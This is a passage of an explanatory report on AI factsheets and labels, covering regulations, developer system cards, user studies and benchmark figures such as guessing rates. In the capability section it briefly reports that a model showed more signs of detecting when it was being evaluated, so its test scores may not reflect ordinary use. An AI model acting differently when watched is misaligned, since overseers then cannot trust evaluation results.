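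After the cards have gone, federal law will still forbid hospitals to discriminate between patients, and hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. Bonta argued that this will be harder without the cards. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts. A large hospital group may be able to insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to read the answers.

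Nonalgorithmic also draws a contrast with a Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% had approval after human reviewers had examined them. The reviewers therefore reversed

(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

of the cases that the AI had not approved. The public learned this because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to obtain them. No factsheet written before launch could have contained that figure. Someone has to keep measuring a tool in use, and the HTI-5 rule also removes the developers' duty to manage risk as part of certification.

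### Agency statements and purchasing forms

Most Australian federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement since early 2025, under a policy from the government's Digital Transformation Agency. The statement explains why the agency uses AI, in which areas of work, whether the public deals with the AI directly, and how the agency monitors it and protects people from harm. Because the statement covers the agency as a whole, someone who wants to know about a particular tool may learn only that the agency uses AI in "service delivery".

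A 2026 audit found that many of these statements were hard to find. This is a more basic problem than a low access rate, because it also hinders journalists and researchers who want to read them. Britain's single repository avoids this problem for the tools that have records.

American cities and counties buy much of their AI from companies and need information about it before they sign a contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José helped to start in 2023, wrote an AI FactSheet for suppliers to complete. It covers the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, test results, and the conditions in which the system performs badly. Suppliers have to complete it only if the buyer requires it.

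The FactSheet has no summary layer, and may not need one, because its reader is a purchasing officer who has a decision to make and can refuse to buy if an answer is missing. A resident who later deals with the system has no such decision to make, cannot refuse the purchase, and may never see the form.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires different information for different kinds of reader. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to supply instructions to the organisations that use the systems. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight. Regulators can demand far more detailed technical documents.

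The applicant gets much less information. An employer that uses such a system will have to tell her that it does, but it does not have to pass on the instructions. Suppose the instructions show that the software makes more mistakes with applicants who have a strong accent. The employer would know this and could have a person check those interviews, but the applicant would have to rely on the employer to do so. These layers are divided by role, and a reader cannot click a link to get from one to the next.

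These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission. The summary covers the main data collections and the internet domains that supplied the most material. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. This duty partly addresses the complaint about how little Meta disclosed for Llama 2. However, the summary was designed largely for copyright holders, such as publishers who want to check whether a company collected text from their websites. It does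 not help a tenant judge whether the model will misread her contract.

The Act's labelling duties have applied since August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated images, sound and text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning realistic fake footage of real people or events, must disclose that it is fake. Unlike most of the other factsheets, these notices reach people without any effort. But they disclose only that AI is involved, and no second layer explains what the system can do or how often it fails.

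### Developers' own summaries

Some AI companies have produced both layers themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a short report on each recent model on its Transparency Hub website. Each report covers topics such as the model's release date, training data, acceptable uses and main safety tests. The second layer is the system card, which gives the methods and results in detail. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 100 pages long.

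The company decides which of those results to put in the summary, which gives it considerable power, as LeaseReader's error rate for scanned contracts showed. In this case, a journalist can at least compare the two documents. Neither layer appears on the screen where people type questions to Claude, so most users won't see either one unless they look for it.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish basic facts with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. They may do so in a system card. The law does not require a separate summary for the public, so companies still choose whether to layer the information.

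The table compares these factsheets. A first layer counts only if the reader meets it without searching.

| Factsheet | Who must publish | Main reader | First layer | Second layer | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British standard | Central departments and some of their public bodies | Public for tier 1, specialists for tier 2 | None, unless the public body sends out the summary | Summary sheet and eight detailed sheets | Central team handles records before publication |
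| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified medical software | Clinicians and hospital committees | None required | 31 attributes, which may be behind a link | Certification bodies, mainly for the software's functions |
| Australian statements | Most federal agencies | Public | None | One statement for the whole agency | Mainly the agency itself |
| GovAI FactSheet | Suppliers, if the buyer insists | Purchasing staff | None | One form per system | The buyer |
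| EU high-risk instructions, from December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems | Organisations that use them | For people affected, a notice that the system is in use | Instructions for the organisation, technical documents for regulators | Makers first, then regulators |
| EU training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Copyright holders and the public | None | Summary of training content | The Commission's AI Office |
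| EU labelling | Chatbot makers, and makers and publishers of AI-generated content | Anyone who meets the AI or its output | Notice that AI is involved | None | Mainly national regulators |
| Anthropic's summary and system card | Anthropic, partly under California law | Public for the summary, specialists for the card | None in the chat itself | Summary page, then the system card | Mainly the company itself |

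## What have tests of AI factsheets found?

People work faster and argue better with a short AI factsheet than with a full report, at least when a researcher has asked them to read it. In the largest comparison, 235 people wrote emails about AI systems. Emails written using a short factsheet scored an average of 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for those written using a full report. In another experiment, patients trusted a device more when its label mentioned regulatory approval. But none of the studies reported here tested whether a factsheet leads people to rely on AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

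### Do people notice the information?

Most researchers who test AI factsheets hand them to participants, so their results begin at the third step of the chain, understanding. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study of news readers, is a partial exception. Its 40 participants, recruited on a research campus, each read twelve short articles. Eight of the articles had a notice at the top about how an AI tool had helped to edit or write them. The notice was a single sentence for one group and, for the other, a paragraph that also mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

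All 40 participants were told to read the notice before the article, but six said afterwards that they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. Prajod and colleagues left these six out of the analysis. That makes sense in a study of how notices affect reading, but it removes the participants most relevant to whether people notice them at all. If 15% of people miss or skip a notice they have been told to read, the share who do so on an ordinary news site is probably much higher.

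Eye-tracking data were complete for 30 people. Those with the one-sentence notice spent about 19% longer looking at the page than those with the paragraph, although they had less to read. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a bare mention of AI leaves readers wondering what it did, which the paragraph explains, so they keep looking for the answer in the article. With only about 15 people in each group, a few slow readers could account for part of the difference. Pupil size and people's own ratings of effort did not differ between the groups.

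In interviews, 22 of the remaining 34 participants preferred the longer notice. Six expected readers to skip anything that long, as they do with cookie banners, and 15 proposed a short notice that readers could expand. The study did not include such a notice, which would be a small layered factsheet, so its results don't show how many of the 15 would have expanded it.

### A short card against a full report

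In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested what people can do with a factsheet once they have it. Their card covers an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, data and accuracy, and where to report problems. They compared it with a longer report on the same topics. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race.

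Each person used the card for one invented supermarket system and the report for another. One system let customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants had to write an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

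| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Which document people used made more difference than their expertise. Members of the public using the card scored higher than compliance experts using the report, and took just over half as long.

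The scoring probably favoured the card to some extent. An email earned top marks if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation, and gave varied arguments about data, benefits, risks and ways to reduce them. The card has a labelled section for nearly all of these, so a participant who worked through it would cover most of what the raters wanted. This helps someone who has to make a case to a committee, but a high score doesn't show that the recommendation was sound, because two participants could give the supermarket opposite advice about installing face recognition and both score 5.

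The experiment by Bogucka and colleagues mainly measured understanding rather than action, because the researchers had told everyone to write to an ethics committee. It also did not test layering. The card has a QR code that leads to the full report, but the outcomes did not include scans. In effect, the experiment compared a first layer with a second layer, each on its own.

Three in ten participants from the public preferred the report to the card. One developer found the card a little simple and suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues do not propose replacing full reports with the card, especially where a company has to prove that it complies with the law.

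An earlier experiment found a similar advantage for short documents. In 2023 Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card. According to Bogucka and colleagues, people thought the longer versions were harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These findings are based on people's impressions, and in the studies of food labels, people's claims to understand a label were a poor guide to whether they did.

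### A card with two layers

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing a layered factsheet. In *Interactive Model Cards*, they built a card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The first level was a bulleted summary, and the second held technical details that stayed hidden until the reader expanded them. Readers could also type in their own sentences and see how the model judged them.

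Crisan and colleagues first showed an ordinary model card and a mock-up of the new one to ten specialists in AI, language technology and ethics. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand the ordinary card or know what to do with it. Then 20 analysts who used such models at work, but had no degree-level training in them, tried a working version of the new card. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained that there was too much information.

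This result can't be credited to the layers alone. The new card also had plainer wording, a better layout and charts, and 15 of the analysts singled out the chance to add their own examples. Everyone saw the ordinary card first and then received a demonstration of the new one, which may have made the new card seem easier.

The evidence is what people said while exploring the card in an hour-long session. It concerns whether they understood the card, but can't show how often a busy analyst would open the second level. One of the specialists had raised the same doubt about the ordinary card, asking "how many people are going to read through all this" while doing their jobs.

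### What readers of short labels get wrong

Short labels can be quick to read but still mislead. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers, engineers and managers, about labels based on the European energy labels for household appliances. Each label rated an image-recognition model overall on a colour scale, and separately for accuracy, speed, power use and robustness.

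Participants liked how fast the labels were to use, and one said it was like shopping for a washing machine. But several misread the ratings. "Robustness" meant how well the model copes with images deliberately altered to confuse it, but one participant thought it meant that the model rarely makes things up. Others could not tell how the separate ratings produced the overall score. One software developer praised the label because it let him decide immediately, even though he had to ask how much weight the score gave to accuracy and to power use.

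All but one of the participants had practical experience with AI, so the general public would probably make more of these mistakes. One participant suggested adding a second page explaining the measures, but this would help only people who read it.

The labels also changed what people talked about. When participants described what they needed from AI in general, they mostly mentioned the quality of its results. When they looked at the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, 20 times each. This fits the idea that whoever chooses the facts for the first layer influences which ones people consider. Interviews can't show whether anyone would choose a different model as a result.

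### What companies write on real factsheets

In the tests so far, researchers supplied the documents or chose the examples. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what suppliers write in answer to the 23 open questions on the GovAI FactSheet, a form that many American cities and counties use when buying AI. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

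The scale ran from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3. Of the 39 FactSheets, 22 scored 1 on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Suppliers did best at explaining what their tools are for, and 16 FactSheets scored 3 on this.

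Some suppliers answered the question about performance by citing a benefit to the buyer, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. Buyers may well want to know this, but time saved doesn't measure how accurate the reports are.

The interviews suggest why the forms give so little detail. The GovAI Coalition puts completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, so suppliers treat them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Suppliers also worry about revealing sensitive information to competitors. The coalition checks whether forms are complete, but not whether they are accurate. Buyers also differ in how much they want to know about the AI. One official didn't care how it worked as long as it solved the problem, while another was always thinking about training data because of the risk to women and people of color.

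Kuehnert and colleagues found the form more promising as a way to start a conversation between buyer and supplier. If a supplier writes that it deals with bias through mandatory human review, the buyer can ask who does the review and what they look for. Even a vague answer can therefore be useful if the buyer has the time and knowledge to follow it up.

An official can notice a FactSheet, read it and understand every word, and still not learn how often the tool fails, because the supplier may not have measured this or may not be willing to share the results. A better summary would not supply the missing information.

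### Which facts make patients trust an AI device?

Patients seem to look for reassurance from outside the company that makes the AI. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people prototype factsheets for AI used in heart medicine. Participants wanted more detail, and they gave weight to signs such as a regulator's approval.

Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, measured how much such facts matter to patients. The 340 participants, all American adults who had seen a doctor in the past three years, considered an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. In the first of two experiments, each person saw 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

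The labels differed in eight facts. The table shows by how many percentage points each fact changed the probability that a participant would pick a device.

| Difference on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Says that a health professional verifies the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| States the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
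| Shares data only if the patient opts in, instead of unless she opts out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Accuracy tested on outside data instead of the developer's own | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Company looks for faults in advance instead of reacting to them | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Participants cared about accuracy but cared little about where the accuracy figure came from, even though outside testing helps show whether the figure will hold for patients unlike those in the developer's data. Zhu suggests that facts about procedures are too abstract for most patients. Participants may also have taken basic safeguards for granted, because the instructions said their own health care provider had recommended the device.

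In the second experiment, participants rated four labels one at a time. They called the label easy to understand in 84% of the ratings, but Zhu did not test whether they understood it. The first experiment suggests that understanding was uneven. High accuracy raised the likelihood of choosing a device by 21 points among people with good health literacy (the ability to read and use health information), but by only 8 points among those with poor health literacy. The latter group may have cared less about accuracy or may not have understood the figures. The sample was unusually well educated, with more than three quarters holding at least a bachelor's degree.

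Zhu's experiments measure understanding only through participants' own ratings. They come closer to measuring whether people act on the information, but the choices were hypothetical and no participant wore the watch.

### More trust or better choices?

People choose well when they rely on AI where it is right and check it where it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. A label can raise trust without helping people do this, and it can make their reliance less appropriate.

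Suppose 1,000 tenants use LeaseReader, each contract has one clause that matters, and 200 of the contracts are scanned. The tool misses that clause in 5% of typed contracts and 22% of scanned ones, and a lawyer giving a second opinion always finds it. With no label, half of the tenants in each group get a second opinion. With a label that states only that a regulator has approved the tool, the share falls to 30% in both groups. With a label that gives the two error rates, the share falls to 30% among tenants with typed contracts but rises to 80% among those with scanned ones.

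| Label | Tenants who rely on the tool alone | Second opinions | Missed clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 42 |
| "Approved by the regulator" | 700 | 300 | 59 |
| Separate error rates | 600 | 400 | 37 |

With the separate rates, for example, 560 tenants with typed contracts and 40 with scanned ones rely on the tool, which gives

560 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.22 ≈ 37 missed clauses

Both labels make tenants more willing to rely on the tool, the approval label more so. The approval label would probably score highest in a survey of trust, but it leads to 17 more missed clauses than no label. The label with separate rates leads to fewer missed clauses and fewer second opinions than no label, because a larger share of the second opinions go to tenants who need them.

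Zhu found an effect similar to the first label's. In the second experiment, mentioning regulatory approval reduced the odds that participants would want a second opinion by 37%, and mentioning oversight by a health professional reduced them by 25%. High accuracy had no clear effect, as the estimate was a 20% reduction but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 4% increase.

Trusting a regulator can be sensible, because most patients can't judge from two percentages whether a heart monitor is good enough, and a regulator employs people who can. But approval applies to the device as a whole, so a patient can't learn from it whether the alert on her wrist is false or whether the watch works less well for people like her. Zhu warns that trust in doctors and the health system may lead patients to expect too much of AI and rely on it too heavily. The experiments could not show whether this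 happened, because the imaginary watch never gave an alert.

The choice in these experiments that comes closest to having a right answer is between a more accurate device and a less accurate one, and people were more likely to choose the more accurate one. This is useful evidence about how people choose a product, but knowing when to believe its output is a separate skill.

The evidence on whether labels raise trust is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. This may be because labels matter most for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. Neither result shows whether people were right to trust the systems.

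A good factsheet may sometimes need to lower trust, so a survey that treats higher trust as success could count a useful factsheet as a failure. Crisan and colleagues wanted their card to encourage what they call productive skepticism. In their first round of interviews, one specialist thought the model performed well for a particular group, then reconsidered after noticing how small the sample was. Their card therefore warned readers when a result rested on very few examples.

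Britain's Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it also evaluated how well its algorithmic transparency records increase public trust in the government's algorithms and understanding of them. It describes the method only as an analysis of published records and gives no results, and none appear to be public as of early December 2026. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear and complete, but measuring their effect on the public would also require asking or testing people who had read them.

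A direct test of appropriate reliance would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two groups the same AI tool and the same cases, including some that the tool gets wrong, and show the factsheet to only one group. They would then compare how often people accept right and wrong answers:

P(accept given the AI is right) − P(accept given the AI is wrong)

A factsheet that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones widens this gap. In the LeaseReader example, the gap is zero with no label or with the approval label, because tenants are equally likely to rely on the tool whether it has caught their clause or missed it. With separate error rates, they rely on it in 61.5% of the cases where it caught the clause and 43.8% of those where it missed it, a gap of nearly 18 percentage points. Even with a good factsheet, people miss many errors, because a tenant can learn from it that scans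 are risky but not whether the tool has misread hers.

### Field trials, access rates and long-run use

None of the studies reported here is a field trial. The experiments paid people to look at factsheets for products they were not about to use, whereas the French supermarket trial measured real purchases and found effects far smaller than those measured in the laboratory. A field trial may be easier to run for AI than for food, because it needs no stickers on packs. Harrow Lane could show a factsheet to a random half of its users and record how many then got a typed copy of their contract or stopped using the tool.

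The same records would give an access rate, which is also missing. Bogucka and colleagues put a QR code on their card, and Crisan and colleagues included details that readers could expand, but neither study set out to measure how often people use such features in ordinary life. Prajod and colleagues recommend notices that expand on demand but leave building and testing them to future work. The case for layering AI factsheets therefore rests largely on what people say they want.

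How people would use factsheets over the long run is just as uncertain. Participants in the news study saw eight notices in about an hour, and some predicted that they would pay less attention to long ones over time. Use could also improve with practice, as people learn where to find the one line they need. In public purchasing, both suppliers and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that a FactSheet can develop as they work together. Researchers could check this by following a few contracts for several years to see whether suppliers fill in the blank answers about performance or buyers stop asking for them.

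## Which findings about food labels carry over to AI factsheets?

Findings about the readers of food labels mostly carry over to AI factsheets. People will probably skip most factsheets and rarely open the second layer, for much the same reasons as with food labels. The successes of food labels carry over less well, because letter grades and better recipes both depend on quantities that anyone can measure in the same way, such as grams of sugar, and AI has few such quantities.

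A finding about food labels should carry over to AI factsheets only if the condition that produced it also holds for AI. Chilean yoghurt makers cut sugar when the law set a limit they could meet by using cheap sweeteners. There is little reason to expect the same effect from a factsheet that looks like a food label but comes with no limit. A designer needs to know what produced each finding, whether the same condition holds for AI, and what to do differently as a result.

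### Reading the first layer and opening the second

Shoppers mostly skip the nutrition panel because they are in a hurry, already know the product, or care more about taste and price. Similar reasons apply to AI factsheets. For example, a tenant opens LeaseReader to learn about her contract rather than the tool itself.

A shopper who reads a yoghurt label once can often rely on it for years, because recipes rarely change, but AI models change much faster. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that it replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app when Argon was only about seven weeks old. Someone who read a factsheet in September may be using a different model by December without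 knowing it.

Unlike a printed label, software can show a fact at the moment it matters. LeaseReader could detect that a tenant has uploaded a scan and show her the 22% error rate then. It could also alert returning users when an error rate changes, instead of asking them to reread the whole factsheet after each update. Both ideas are based on the reasons shoppers don't read labels, but neither has been tested on AI factsheets.

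The finding that few people open the second layer carries over most clearly, because some of the evidence already comes from software. Hardly any software shoppers opened the licence agreement, probably because they expected nothing useful there, and many AI users would be right to expect the same of a factsheet's second layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. These matter to a regulator, but they don't help a tenant decide whether to trust an AI summary of her lease.

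Any fact that would change what an ordinary user does therefore belongs in the first layer. Developers can write the second layer for specialists and AI assistants that may read it on users' behalf.

### Small effects on choice

Food labels change choices only slightly because they compete with taste, price and habit, and because they often repeat what people already know. In Chile, warnings had a lasting effect only on cereals that people had misjudged.

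As with food labels, AI factsheets compete with price and habit, and many users have no choice of tool at all. A nurse can't switch to another sepsis alert, so even a very good factsheet won't change which one she uses.

Factsheets may also have larger effects than food labels do, for two reasons. People probably know less about how an AI tool fails than about what is in a chocolate bar, so they can learn more from a factsheet. They can also act on what they learn without giving up the tool. A tenant who learns that scans are risky can keep using LeaseReader and ask someone to check this one contract, whereas a shopper who acts on a food label usually has to give up the biscuits she wanted.

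Until someone runs a field trial, the cautious forecast is that AI factsheets will have a small effect. Designers can make a larger effect more likely by choosing facts that would surprise users and putting a possible action next to each.

### Grades and words that judge

Nutri-Score helps people rank pizzas because its designers decided in advance how much salt, sugar and fibre should count. Critics can dispute the weights, but the same weights apply to every pizza. A similar grade could work for a narrow AI task. For example, if an independent laboratory tested five lease-reading tools on the same 1,000 contracts, it could give each one a meaningful grade from A to E.

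A general-purpose chatbot is harder to grade overall because its users want different things from it. An overall grade would have to weigh coding against medical advice, and a model might deserve an A for one and a D for the other. Some of the people Fischer and colleagues interviewed couldn't tell where the total came from, even though it combined only four ratings.

People understand interpretive labels better partly because they don't have to calculate, and that part of the finding carries over to AI factsheets. About a quarter of American adults couldn't multiply 250 calories by four servings, so few tenants will work out a rate for scanned contracts from an average and a breakdown of the test data. A factsheet should give the rate and a plain explanation of whether it is good or bad for a particular task.

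### Capability: what a guessing rate tells a user

AI capability has no stable unit like the grams of sugar on a food label, because every figure depends on the questions, the scoring and the model's settings. The tests are also often weak. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks, or standard tests. Only 16% included any statistical check of the benchmark itself, and about 22% lacked a definition of what they were meant to measure.

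One of the more useful figures shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The test, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers. The company, which compares AI models, calls the result a "hallucination rate". In simplified form, it is

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + admissions of not knowing)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into an answer. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting.

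According to these figures, when Argon doesn't have a fact, it nearly always replies that it doesn't, while GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than half the time. Someone who needs the legal deadline for returning a deposit and can't check the answer has a reason to prefer Argon.

But a user could easily take 59% to mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets most questions wrong. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, got more questions right, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have matched or beaten the 58% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That leaves at most 42 questions in 100 that it failed to answer correctly, so the wrong answers number at most

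0.59 × 42 ≈ 25 in 100

The rate also doesn't measure how much the model knows. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results from an earlier version of the test, which allow a comparison between Argon and the older GPT-6 Astra. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and guessing rates.

| Model and test | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Admits not knowing | Share of its answers that are right |
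|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September test | 51% | 63 | 19 | 18 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September test | 15% | 50 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October test | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October test | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

On the September test, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. A quiz writer who checks everything might accept the extra wrong answers to get the extra right ones, but a patient might not. The guessing rate alone would not show this trade-off. A model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero, and the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

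Argon's own rate fell from 15% to 4% in four weeks, probably because the company had updated the test in between, although GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly moved. Rates with the same name may not be comparable either. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Outside testers put the same model at 51%, so the two tests must measure very different things. If a law required every developer to print a hallucination rate but didn't specify the test, the numbers would be useless for comparison.

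An average can also hide where and how often a tool fails. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 simple tasks in groups of four related tasks. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they completed all four tasks in only 85.8% of groups. Most of this drop is expected, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Still, someone who uses a tool every day will notice failures more than they would expect from a 97% success rate. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters to users who need the tool to read pictures.

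Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas measuring the sugar in a yoghurt doesn't change the amount. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation. A good score on a factsheet could therefore partly reflect how the model behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use.

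A capability line should therefore give the task, the error rate and the test date, and the second layer should give the model version and settings. A quiz score would be irrelevant for LeaseReader, because the tool works from the contract the tenant supplies, not from memory.

### Will developers improve what a factsheet measures?

Food companies changed recipes when the nutrient was measurable, the limit was achievable, a substitute was cheap and someone might check. Guessing by AI models seems to meet at least one of these conditions, in that it is cheap to reduce. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

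This happened within a year of the test's introduction, but that doesn't prove that publishing the figure caused the change. The rate then went back up, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the updated test to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A yoghurt maker works to keep its product below the limit, but OpenAI evidently didn't see a need to keep its rate low, and none of the rules on AI factsheets sets a threshold for it.

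Factsheets are likely to have side effects too. Argon guessed far less than most leading models, but on the September test it answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similarly, Chilean cereals lost sugar but gained salt.

Unlike yoghurt makers, AI developers can also train a model on the test questions, which raises its score without making it better at anything else. Testers can make this harder by keeping their questions private, and Artificial Analysis built most of the October 2026 version of its overall index on private data sets.

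The reformulation finding may therefore carry over to narrow tasks where a regulator sets a limit and an independent tester uses hidden questions. The food evidence gives little reason to expect that general factsheets that developers fill in themselves will lead to better products.

### Purpose: easy for a tool, hard for a chatbot

A nutrition label doesn't need to state the food's purpose, because people buy food to eat it. The purpose of a narrow AI tool is easy to state. LeaseReader, for example, is for tenants with home rental contracts. In the forms that American cities collect from AI suppliers, the suppliers explained purpose better than any other topic.

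A general-purpose chatbot has too many intended uses to list in full, and a short summary such as "helps with writing, research and everyday questions" rules out almost nothing. A factsheet would be more useful if it named a few common uses that the developer has tested, and a few for which people should not rely on the chatbot's answers. The chatbot could also show a line from the factsheet only when it applies, such as a note on medical accuracy when someone asks about a dose.

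Archiwaranguprok and colleagues propose "AI nutrition labels" that summarise how a model treats people instead of what it can do. They argue that two models with similar capability scores can affect users very differently. In their tests, an AI plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model being tested, and another AI judges the model's replies. One measure is whether the model helps a student reason through a problem or simply does the homework. The ten models they tested showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided harmful ones in only 53.1%.

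The label is layered because readers can trace a score back to the measures and transcripts behind it. But the conversations are simulated, so the scores show how models behave, not what happened to real users. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The summary also combines 809 measures, which raises the question of how much each should count, as a food grade does. A parent worried about emotional dependence, for example, needs the score for that rather than the average.

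### Source: the company, the model or the data?

"Source" can mean the company that sells a tool, the model inside it, or the data the model learned from. A tenant who wants to complain needs to know the company, an engineer who hears about a fault in a model needs its name and version, and a researcher looking for bias needs the data.

Food labels give little guidance on disclosing who supplied the parts of an AI system, because nutrition research is about what is in the food, not who supplied it. A biscuit maker can also usually find out what is in its flour, whereas AI companies often can't find out what went into the models they build on. Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they had no access to those models' training data, even when a public agency asked for it. Some wanted the form to offer a standard list of common models instead, since "everyone is using GPT".

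A factsheet for the underlying model doesn't fill the gap. NTIA noted in 2024 that Google had published a card for its PaLM 2 model but nothing for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. Even a good card may not apply to the finished product. Winecoff and Bogen point out that protections against harmful output may stop working once another company has adapted the model. Harrow Lane adapted its model with 40,000 contracts, so it can't simply copy the original developer's safety results.

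A model's performance also depends on which company runs it. Several hosts may offer the same openly available model, and some compress it or limit the length of its answers to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with its own copies of the same models, and 24 of the services, about a quarter, scored clearly lower.

For an ordinary user, the first layer should name the company responsible and give its contact details. Information about the model, version, host and training data belongs in the second layer, where the people who can use it are more likely to look.

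### Do professional buyers make the analogy stronger?

Shoppers choose between rival foods every week, spend their own money and can switch next time, but many people who deal with AI systems don't choose them. An employer buys the hiring software, a hospital buys the sepsis alert, and a council buys the tool that flags late rent. The applicant, patient or tenant needs to know that the system is in use and how to challenge a decision, and nutrition labels don't have to provide such information.

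Factsheets might seem more likely to work for professional buyers, who have a reason to read them and can refuse to buy. The GovAI Coalition alone has grown to more than 600 public organisations, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. Together, these organisations have far more influence over a supplier than any one shopper has over a food company.

Agencies that buy AI systems may lack the expertise to judge a supplier's answers, even when the supplier answers in full. Some rely instead on general certificates such as SOC 2, which covers an organisation's security controls but not whether its AI gives correct answers. Suppliers also withhold information because competitors could obtain it through public-records laws. And a buyer's interests may differ from those of the people affected, since a council saves staff time by using a system whose mistakes harm tenants.

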